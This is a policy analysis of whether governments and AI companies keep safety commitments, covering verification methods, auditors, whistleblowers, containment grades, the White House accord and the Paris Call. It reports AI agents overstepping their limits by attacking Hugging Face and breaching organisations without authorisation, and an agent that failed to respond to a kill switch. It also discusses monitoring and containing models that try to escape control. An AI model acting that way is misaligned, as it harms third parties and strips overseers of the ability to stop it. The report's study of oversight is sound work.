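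Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold regular talks on AI. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the first session of the new US–China AI dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November.

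It is unclear whether this session took place, and neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. It added that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit. That summit ended eight days before the planned session, so what happened there does not show whether the session took place. Officials could also have met quietly as part of the trade talks.

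Whether the governments kept this promise also depends on how it was worded. Both governments' announcements named November, but according to the Taiwanese report, the two sides agreed on the fourth quarter, which would allow a session in December. A lenient scorer might even count Xi's remarks to Trump on 19 November as the exchange. For now, the fairest score is "unconfirmed".

The incident channel had also made little visible progress. No public statement specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other,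 and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

These steps would be better signals than the warmth of the summit, where Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged. A government that didn't intend to use the channel could be just as friendly, but it would have less reason to hire staff or impose reporting duties on its own companies. Two months without such steps is only weak evidence that the governments don't intend to use the channel, since they often take longer to set up something new.

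### Reversals by the same leaders and by new ones

| Promise | Outcome by early December 2026 | Who changed course | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test reporting, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | A new president | His party had promised to repeal it |
| Bletchley cooperation, 2023 | Summits continued, but the US and Britain rejected the Paris statement | New governments in both countries | Trump's campaign in the US, little in Britain |
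| British law on powerful models, 2024 | Not passed | The same party, later under a new leader | No bill in the first King's Speech |
| EU high-risk duties, 2024 | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | The Commission under the same president, with legislators' agreement | Late technical standards |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | No known breach, but outsiders cannot check | Nobody | None |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | November session unconfirmed | Nobody so far | No announced staff or alert threshold for the incident channel |

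Missing preparatory work was an early signal that could have revealed the British and European delays. A government that means to regulate on a certain date has to draft a bill or finish the standards first, and outsiders can see whether it has. Officials' renewed assurances were misleading. Kyle repeated the promise of a law, and the Commission's spokesman ruled out a pause.

Biden's officials, by contrast, were doing the preparatory work, and nothing in their conduct pointed to the repeal. The warning came from their opponents, as it did before the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. Forecasting whether a government's promise will survive an election therefore requires estimating who will win, what the winner has promised, and how easily the winner could undo the policy. A president could revoke Biden's order with one signature, but the EU had to pass a new law just to postpone its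 duties.

The US–China dialogue has little protection of this kind, because it rests on an understanding between two leaders, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

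## Can outsiders check whether an AI commitment is kept?

Even parties that distrust each other can keep an agreement if each would probably notice a breach by the other and could punish it. Verification is how others establish whether a party is complying, and it gives even an insincere party a reason to comply.

Suppose a developer would gain 100 by secretly breaking a promise and would lose 400 if others found out, whether through fines, lost customers or a rival's decision to stop holding back. Cheating pays unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. In general, a party that weighs only its own gains and losses complies when:

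chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The chance of detection has to include every step between the breach and the penalty. If outsiders notice half of all breaches, can prove 70% of those and punish 60% of the proven ones, the developer is punished for only 21% of its breaches. In this example, that is too few to deter it, but punishing 80% of the proven breaches would raise the figure to 28%, which would be enough without better monitoring. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, as California's $1 million maximum often would be, even certain detection would not deter the developer.

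Slow breaches are easier to deter than quick ones because outsiders have more time to notice them. If outsiders have a 10% chance each month of noticing a forbidden training run, they have a 27% chance of noticing one that lasts three months. They would be much less likely to notice that a developer had skipped a one-week safety test.

An inspection that finds nothing is also evidence of compliance. Suppose inspectors catch 70% of breaches and never accuse a party that is complying. A clean report then raises an observer's estimate of compliance from 50% to 77%. If they catch only 20% of breaches, it raises the estimate to 56%. An observer therefore needs to know how likely inspectors are to catch a breach before relying on a clean report.

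### Why parties refuse inspection

States rarely limit their weapons and let each other check, even though doing so could often save them a great deal of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state could secretly arm and another watches it. The watching state rewards restraint and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. An effort to arm succeeds in any period with probability λ, and everyone can see when it does. If it fails, monitoring still detects the effort with probability τ. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the first state complies when:

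[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward ≥ λ × gain from the weapons − cost of the effort

The bracket is the total chance that cheating is discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that the values are 100 for the reward, 500 for the weapons and 5 for the effort. If an effort has a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to detect at least 39% of failed efforts. If the chance of success is 20% and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 94%. A technology that lets a state gain an advantage quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

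Security limits how much inspection a state can allow, because beyond some level of access the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If that limit were 60% detection in the example, the two states could reach a deal in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this danger some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow complete access.

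Coe and Vaynman find a trade-off between verifying compliance and revealing information an adversary could exploit in several historical negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

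Other scholars blame domestic politics for many failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy only because the inspections that would reassure them are too dangerous for the other side to accept. Their cases don't fully distinguish between the two explanations, since a government that wants to avoid a deal for political reasons can claim that its objection is about security.

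AI companies face a similar trade-off between allowing inspection and protecting their methods. An evaluator who can read a developer's training code could leak those methods to a rival. A company may therefore refuse access even if it is complying, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a breach.

### Is AI too hard to inspect?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In the study of dual-use technology cited earlier, Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by how many uses they have and how recognisable the military ones are.

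| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections show why the second feature matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. Most governments could accept this because a visit to a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's army or navy. An inspector inside a large data centre, however, might see work for banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

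Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right of this table and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. They suggest that states should instead agree to limit behaviour whose effects others can observe, such as attacks on particular targets. But other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

Coe and Vaynman's pessimism applies most directly to agreements that ban military uses and permit civilian ones. If a rule requires tests for every model above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know what each model is for, but they would still need access to sensitive data centres. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make compliance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such tools would let a state safely accept more checking.

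### What outsiders can already see

AI commitments differ greatly in how much they require outsiders to see.

| Subject of the commitment | What outsiders can observe | What they usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether a document exists, when it appeared and how it changed | Whether staff follow it |
| Release decisions | When a product became available and to whom it was offered | Which tests the company ran or skipped beforehand |
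| Large training runs | Construction, power supply and some chip purchases | What the chips are computing |
| Internal deployment | Very little, apart from accidents and leaks | Which models staff use, and with what safeguards |
| Security practice | Stated policies and publicised failures | Whether the protections work |

The Seoul pledge was easy to score because it required companies to publish a document by a known date. Anthropic's promise to delay training is harder to score because outsiders can see when the company releases its next model, but would have trouble telling whether pre-training began in January or in December.

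Internal deployment is even harder to check, because a developer can use a model for months before any customer sees it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies had often not deployed safeguards internally. This is the judgement of two informed people rather than a count, and outsiders have no public data to check it against.

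To check whether a company has kept a commitment, outsiders need to know what the commitment requires as well as what the company did. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Without the text, an outsider could see everything a company did and still not know whether it had complied.

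### How could states check each other?

MIRI, a research institute that studies extreme risks from AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that to verify a limit on AI development, governments need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. To help locate the chips, manufacturers and buyers could register each advanced chip, and inspectors could compare the register with what they find in data centres. The register would miss chips that smugglers had diverted or that a country had made in secret.

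*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines rules for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that a state had described its declared work accurately and had done no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six ways to do this. It draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

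| Method | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and check it against declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
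| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and check that the total computing adds up | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Has precedents, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Exists, but other countries may be unable to verify its findings |

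The third method works a little like a financial audit. A state declares that its data centre trained a certain model and keeps records of the training. Inspectors pick parts of the training at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the parts are false, repeating 20 parts has a 64% chance of exposing at least one false part, and repeating 50 has a 92% chance. Inspectors can also use power readings to estimate the data centre's total computing. If the declared work explains only 80% of it, the state has to account for the rest.

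The sampling figures assume that inspectors can detect false records by repeating the recorded work. Baker and colleagues list this detection as an open problem, because a state could design code and data to pass partial checks. They expect that states will still be able to evade both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

One proposal is to use several methods together so that each covers for the others' weaknesses. Three independent methods that each catch 30% of breaches would together catch about 66%. But the methods that rely on staff are not fully independent, because a small and loyal group could deceive interviewers, avoid informants and produce no whistleblowers. Extra methods also produce more false alarms. If six independent methods each have a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state, there is a 26% chance that at least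 one will. Governments would need to decide in advance how to respond to an ambiguous finding, or they might repeat the mistake made over Iraq.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify now and which would take about five years of serious effort before states could verify them.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
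|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

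By this assessment, the United States and China could already verify much of what an exchange of safety practices would involve, but not yet a limit on large training runs. Human control of military decisions, which Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on, is close to the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. Inspections would probably provide little evidence of whether that understanding is being kept, even if both governments want to honour it.

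Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could analyse confidential records without revealing them. They are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe because they think cryptography and special hardware can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Nobody has shown this at the scale of a treaty, and their conclusion that outsiders can check compliance assumes that governments begin work years before they need the results.

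The two 2025 studies of verification also differ in scope. Baker and colleagues concentrate on very large computing projects, which limits how much inspectors have to see. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they can, inspectors will have to cover far more sites, and a regime that watches only the largest will miss important breaches.

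Even perfect verification would show only that a state had followed the rule. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for safety, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define it. Such a limit may become less useful as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halved each year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that had originally needed eight times as much computation.

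### Auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Checking a company is easier in some ways than checking a state, because a government can legally require a company to give inspectors access. Without such a requirement, the company decides how much to show. An audit can be a short review of one product, based on documents the company selected, or it can involve continuous access designed to catch deliberate deception. The external auditors that the September accord calls for could do either kind.

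Whoever pays for an audit may also influence it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that the United States lead such a body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. An industry body can hire people who understand the technology, but its members would have reason to keep its tests easy.

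*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) instead proposes placing dedicated examiners inside companies, as American regulators do at major banks and nuclear power plants. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI embedded that autumn are a partial exception, although they work under terms the companies agreed to.

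Access alone does not deter a breach, so an evaluator's right to report what it finds can matter as much as its access. Suppose an embedded evaluator would notice 80% of breaches but could tell a regulator or the public about only a quarter of those. The developer would then face a 20% chance of a penalty for a breach, below the 25% needed for deterrence in the opening example.

Employees often see more than any auditor. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If ten people know, the chance that somebody reports it is about 10%. If 100 know, the chance is 63%, and the developer would need to keep the number who know below 29 to stay under the 25% threshold. These figures may overstate how well whistleblowing works, since the Soviet biological weapons programme employed people at dozens of sites and still went 17 years before its most damaging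 defection. Fear of punishment can make all employees less willing to report, in which case their chances of reporting are not independent.

Legal protection like California's can make it less risky for employees to report problems, but they also need to know whom they may contact and what will happen after they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. A published policy lets outsiders judge whether an employee could report a problem without going through the managers responsible for it.

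### Guidelight's grades for containment

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, used only public material to grade Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on how they would contain a model that tried to escape human control. The grades covered six practices from Guidelight's own standard, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. These included monitoring models used inside the company, stopping work after a rise in suspicious behaviour, and publishing the results of independent checks.

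The graders also looked for a containment plan, a protocol written in advance that specifies which permissions the company will take away from the model, who may keep working with it, and when the company must shut it down. They found little public evidence that companies had such plans. OpenAI got the highest score, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta got the lowest.

OpenAI did best largely because it had suspended work after safety incidents and described what it would do before restarting, although it had no formal public plan for future incidents. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and one of the critics in the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, linked OpenAI's improved grade to what it disclosed after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can therefore earn a better grade by handling an accident in public than by quietly avoiding one. Timing also mattered, because Anthropic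 did not announce its own suspension of cyber tests until 31 August, after the grades came out.

Anthropic had come first in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer. The two results are compatible because the institute assessed safety much more broadly. They show how much a ranking can depend on which practices the graders choose, even when both groups look at many of the same documents.

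A company with a low grade may still have a plan. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had a process for restricting a model or taking it offline, and that it had used this process. According to Inc. Russia, Google said the report did not reflect all its safety measures but did not answer whether it had an unpublished containment plan, and Meta declined to say whether it had one. These replies are weak evidence either way, since a company could decline to answer because its plan is poor or because its plan is secret.

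Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said companies may avoid publishing detailed plans partly because a broken promise could lead to a lawsuit for misleading advertising. Her point fits the earlier objection that binding rules lead companies to promise less. Confidential review by a regulator would reduce this problem, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

### Breaches the developer has not noticed

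All these methods work best when somebody inside the company knows about the breach. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows that nobody inside may know. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

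| Date in July 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI could have reported about its agents |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently no known attack |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Apparently still no known link |
| 20 | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers | A probable breach of their limits |

If OpenAI had promised that its agents would never enter other companies' systems, it would have been in breach for about a week before it knew. A spokesperson asked on 15 July whether OpenAI was complying could honestly have said yes. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that the agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Lieu was arguing for new legislation, but the delay between the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it supports his concern about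 monitoring.

Anthropic's incidents involved a longer delay before disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that three organisations had been breached during tests dating back to April. The earliest tests therefore took place at least three months before the public disclosure, although this does not establish when Anthropic first knew of the breaches. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security research institute IST, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the models' actions in these and similar incidents.

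A penalty cannot deter accidental breaches directly, but it can give a developer a reason to monitor for them. Suppose better internal monitoring would cut the yearly chance of an accidental breach from 20% to 10%, and the penalty for a detected breach is 400. If outsiders detect 25% of breaches, the monitoring saves the developer an average of 10 a year in penalties. If they detect 75%, it saves 30. Stronger outside checks can therefore make it worthwhile for a developer to pay for better internal monitoring.

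If penalties fall mainly on developers who knew of a problem, they can also discourage developers from looking for one. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could have this effect. A developer that keeps few records of what its agents do can more easily make a false statement in good faith, and the exception could protect it unless a court decides that keeping so few records was unreasonable.

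## How can one estimate whether a new pledge will be kept?

An observer who cannot inspect a developer still has to decide how much to rely on its promises. One rough method is to split the pledge into checkable parts, start each part from the rate at which others kept comparable promises, and adjust for how the new promise differs. This gives a probability for each part, which the observer can later compare with what happened.

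### Checkable parts and comparable promises

A checkable part of a pledge names one party, one act, one date and the evidence that will show whether the act took place. Observers should write these down before the date, because afterwards it is tempting to read the wording in whichever way fits the forecast. It also helps to write separate tests for whether a company keeps its promise in form and in substance. It keeps the promise in form if its conduct matches the text, which is how this report defines compliance, and in substance if it also does what a reasonable reader was relying on.

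The base rate should come from promises by similar parties to do similar things. Companies averaged 53% on the 2023 White House pledges, and governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their election pledges. Of the 13 companies that had no safety framework when they signed the Seoul commitments, seven (54%) published one by the deadline. These rates are similar but measure different things. The Seoul figure is the best match for a promise to produce something by a set date. None of the three closely matches a promise to stop training while a rival continues, so an observer should use a wide range for that kind of pledge.

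Splitting a pledge into parts also shows how hard it is to keep all of it. If a company has an independent 80% chance of keeping each of five parts, its chance of keeping all five is about 33%. The parts are seldom independent, because the same managers decide on all of them, so the true chance could be anywhere up to 80%.

### Adjusting the base rate

| Feature of the new promise | Effect on the estimate |
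|---|---|
| Precise wording | Raises the estimate for substance, while vague wording raises it for form |
| A fixed deadline | Usually raises it, unless the time is too short |
| High cost of compliance | Lowers it, most of all if the company would lose its lead |
| A penalty for breach | Raises it if the expected penalty rivals the gain from cheating |
| Independent checking | Raises it, mostly by making a penalty more likely |
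| Rivals that also comply | Raises it where compliance slows a company down |
| Stable leadership | Raises it, more so for distant deadlines |

An observer can make each adjustment by multiplying the odds by a number that works like a likelihood ratio. These multipliers are mostly guesswork, and small errors compound. Someone who sets the multiplier 1.5 times too high for each of the seven features will turn a base rate of 54% into an estimate of 95%.

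An observer should adjust the comparison group's compliance rate only for ways in which the new pledge differs from that group. For example, the Seoul commitments carried no penalty, so an observer who starts from their rate should not lower it because a new pledge also lacks one. The observer should make one adjustment for penalties and checking together, because a penalty does not deter violations that nobody can detect.

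An observer should make one further adjustment for sincerity and early goodwill together, and it should be limited because a sincere company can still run out of time, lose its chief executive or face a rival that has caught up. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of being sincere, sincere companies keep this kind of promise 75% of the time, and insincere ones keep it 35% of the time because it is fairly easy to keep. The estimate is then 63%, and a friendly gesture that sincere companies make twice as often as insincere ones raises it to 68%. Complete proof of sincerity would raise it only to 75%. A signature, a speech at the signing and a supportive post the next day may all come from one decision to look cooperative, so an observer should count them as one gesture.

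### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Alphabet (Google's parent), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company promised to:

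1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
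4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the teams' and auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, Business Standard reported. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

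A failure of control could still be expensive for a company. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But those costs would result from harm caused by a model, and a company could miss every date in the accord without its models causing any harm.

Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He also told reporters that it was only "a start". Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. That is a reason for self-policing, but also for doubting that an outside auditor will find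 much. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves. Companies that want to avoid such a law have a reason to be seen meeting the accord's dates. This makes them more likely to comply in form, but does much less to make them comply in substance.

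### The milestones of 3 December

The September text had no dates, but the administration and the companies added some on 3 December. The five resulting milestones are specific enough to forecast. The probability ranges below are the author's own illustrative judgements for a typical signatory.

| Milestone and date | Kept in form if the company | Kept in substance if, in addition | Form | Substance |
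|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December 2026 | Gives a team the job of checking its controls | The team can see training and internal use, and managers fix what it finds | 90–97% | 35–55% |
| External auditor, 31 December | Signs a contract with an outside evaluator | The evaluator can test the controls and report failures without the company's consent | 75–90% | 10–30% |
| Announced process for internal controls, 31 December | Publishes a plan for introducing them | The plan names specific controls and gives dates that outsiders can check | 70–90% | 20–40% |
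| Minimum internal standards, 31 January 2027 | Adopts written standards | The standards forbid something the company would otherwise do, and staff follow them | 80–95% | 15–35% |
| Board committee, 31 January | Has a committee of independent directors meet to review compliance | The committee has an auditor's findings in front of it and acts on them | 65–85% | 5–20% |

The pledge to hire an external auditor can serve as an example. The Seoul compliance rate of seven companies in 13 gives starting odds of 1.17 to 1. Hiring an auditor takes less work than writing a safety framework, which might double the odds. "Auditor" could mean almost any outside evaluator, so the odds of compliance in form might double again. The White House named a date and has met the companies about it, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. However, the companies had only about three months after signing the accord, compared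 with almost nine between Seoul and Paris, and they learned the date only four weeks ahead, so the odds fall by a quarter. The final odds are 5.25 to 1, a probability of 84%.

To estimate whether the company will keep the pledge in substance, a better starting point is the 38% of Seoul signatories that fully met their commitments in the Midas Project's assessment. Giving the auditor a free hand means showing outsiders how the company trains and uses its models, which might halve the odds. The short deadline, as before, reduces the odds by a quarter, which leaves a probability of about 18%.

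The table gives estimates for a typical signatory, but Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work by November, so both are close to certain to meet this milestone formally. Anthropic is ahead on substance because it cannot veto METR's findings. Estimates for the other four companies should be somewhat lower than those in the table.

The remaining features matter little over such a short period. Few chief executives will leave within two months, and hiring an auditor does not make a company fall behind its rivals. These features would matter a great deal for a promise to delay a model until 2028.

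These companies can easily announce an internal team, because most of them already employ people who could be given the title. It is harder to establish whether managers listen to the team, and a company can have a capable team without fixing the problems it finds. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

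The exact wording of the third milestone matters. CNA summarised it as a process for introducing controls. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quoted the White House as promising "a roadmap and timeline". A statement of principles might count as a process but would not be a timeline. Under either wording, the companies have promised to announce a plan by 31 December, and that plan can set any date for the controls themselves.

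The minimum standards may be impossible to score. CNA quotes the White House as saying that the companies committed to "having in place" such standards, which does not require them to publish any. If the standards stay private, an outsider could not tell whether the six companies had adopted strict ones or weak ones.

The deadline for the board committee to meet falls one month after the deadline to hire an auditor. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 31 days to understand a company's systems, test its controls and write a report before the committee met. Some committees will probably meet on time but review a description of the controls rather than evidence that they work. The table also applies a stricter test than the White House's wording, which only requires a company to "aim" to hold the meeting.

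If each of the six companies has an independent 84% chance of hiring an auditor on time, there is only a 35% chance that all six will. Counting how many companies kept the accord is therefore more informative than judging them as a group, as news reports may do. The White House may offer its own verdict, but it is not a neutral judge. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president heralded the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and a failed accord would be an argument for regulation.

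### Scoring the forecasts

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that also works for forecasts of whether a promise will be kept. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, the forecaster writes the probability as a number from 0 to 1, records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

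| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 84% that a company hires an auditor on time | It does | (0.84 − 1)² = 0.026 |
| 18% that the auditor can report failures freely | It can | (0.18 − 1)² = 0.672 |

The average here is 0.35, worse than forecasting 50% both times, because the second forecast was confident and wrong. If the company had restricted its auditor, as the forecaster expected, the second error would have been 0.032 and the average 0.029.

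Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q, the expected score is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the probability she announces, q, so she does best by setting q equal to p. If p is 84%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.134, while announcing 100% raises it to 0.160 (lower is better).

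An observer should compare the forecaster's score with that of a forecast that uses the base rate for every part of the pledge. If the forecaster's adjustments to the base rate didn't improve the score, they weren't useful. Five milestones and six companies give 30 outcomes, but these may not be independent. If the White House lost interest in January, most companies might relax their efforts at the same time, and the 30 outcomes would be closer to a single test.

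An observer needs to decide in advance how to count milestones whose outcomes are undisclosed. Counting them as broken would make companies that complied quietly look as if they had not. Dropping them would leave a sample dominated by the companies that disclose the most, which are probably also the most likely to comply. Counting them separately avoids both errors, and a large count is a reason to trust the pledge less.

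### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It covers more subjects than the White House accord but gives no dates for any of them.

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Of the six companies in the White House accord,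 only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Paris list.

The list of signatories varies by source. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan counts six signatories and reports that leaders of all three added countries took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may have mixed participants with signatories. The text varies slightly too. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian copy does not. An observer who plans to score the declaration should save a copy.

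Developers of frontier models promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. They also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and to work on clear governance with independent oversight. Together with governments and researchers, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

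Signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A developer in a country with no such standards would keep that promise without doing anything.

The shutdown promise, which has no equivalent in the White House accord, covers internal use, where outsiders can see the least. It is also hard to check because a shutdown mechanism can exist but not work. Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI had paused testing after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch".

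Without a timetable, nobody can show that a company has broken most of these promises, only that it has not kept them yet. Anyone estimating whether a promise will be kept therefore has to choose a date, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. If the signatories had a steady 30% chance each year of setting up the repository, the probability that it would exist would be 30% after one year, 51% after two and 66% after three.

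The author's further illustrative estimates are for 9 November 2027, the declaration's first anniversary. The author sees a 90–97% chance that Anthropic and OpenAI will have published the capabilities and known risks of their main new models by then, mostly because they already did so before signing. The author sees a 15–35% chance that a public repository will exist with comparable results from at least three of the developers. The repository is the better test because it would be new, visible to everyone and impossible for one company to produce alone.

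Macron said everyone at the meeting had committed to better independent evaluation, faster sharing of warnings and more responsibility for developers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit questioned how anyone would enforce the commitments and how much they could achieve without the two leading AI powers.

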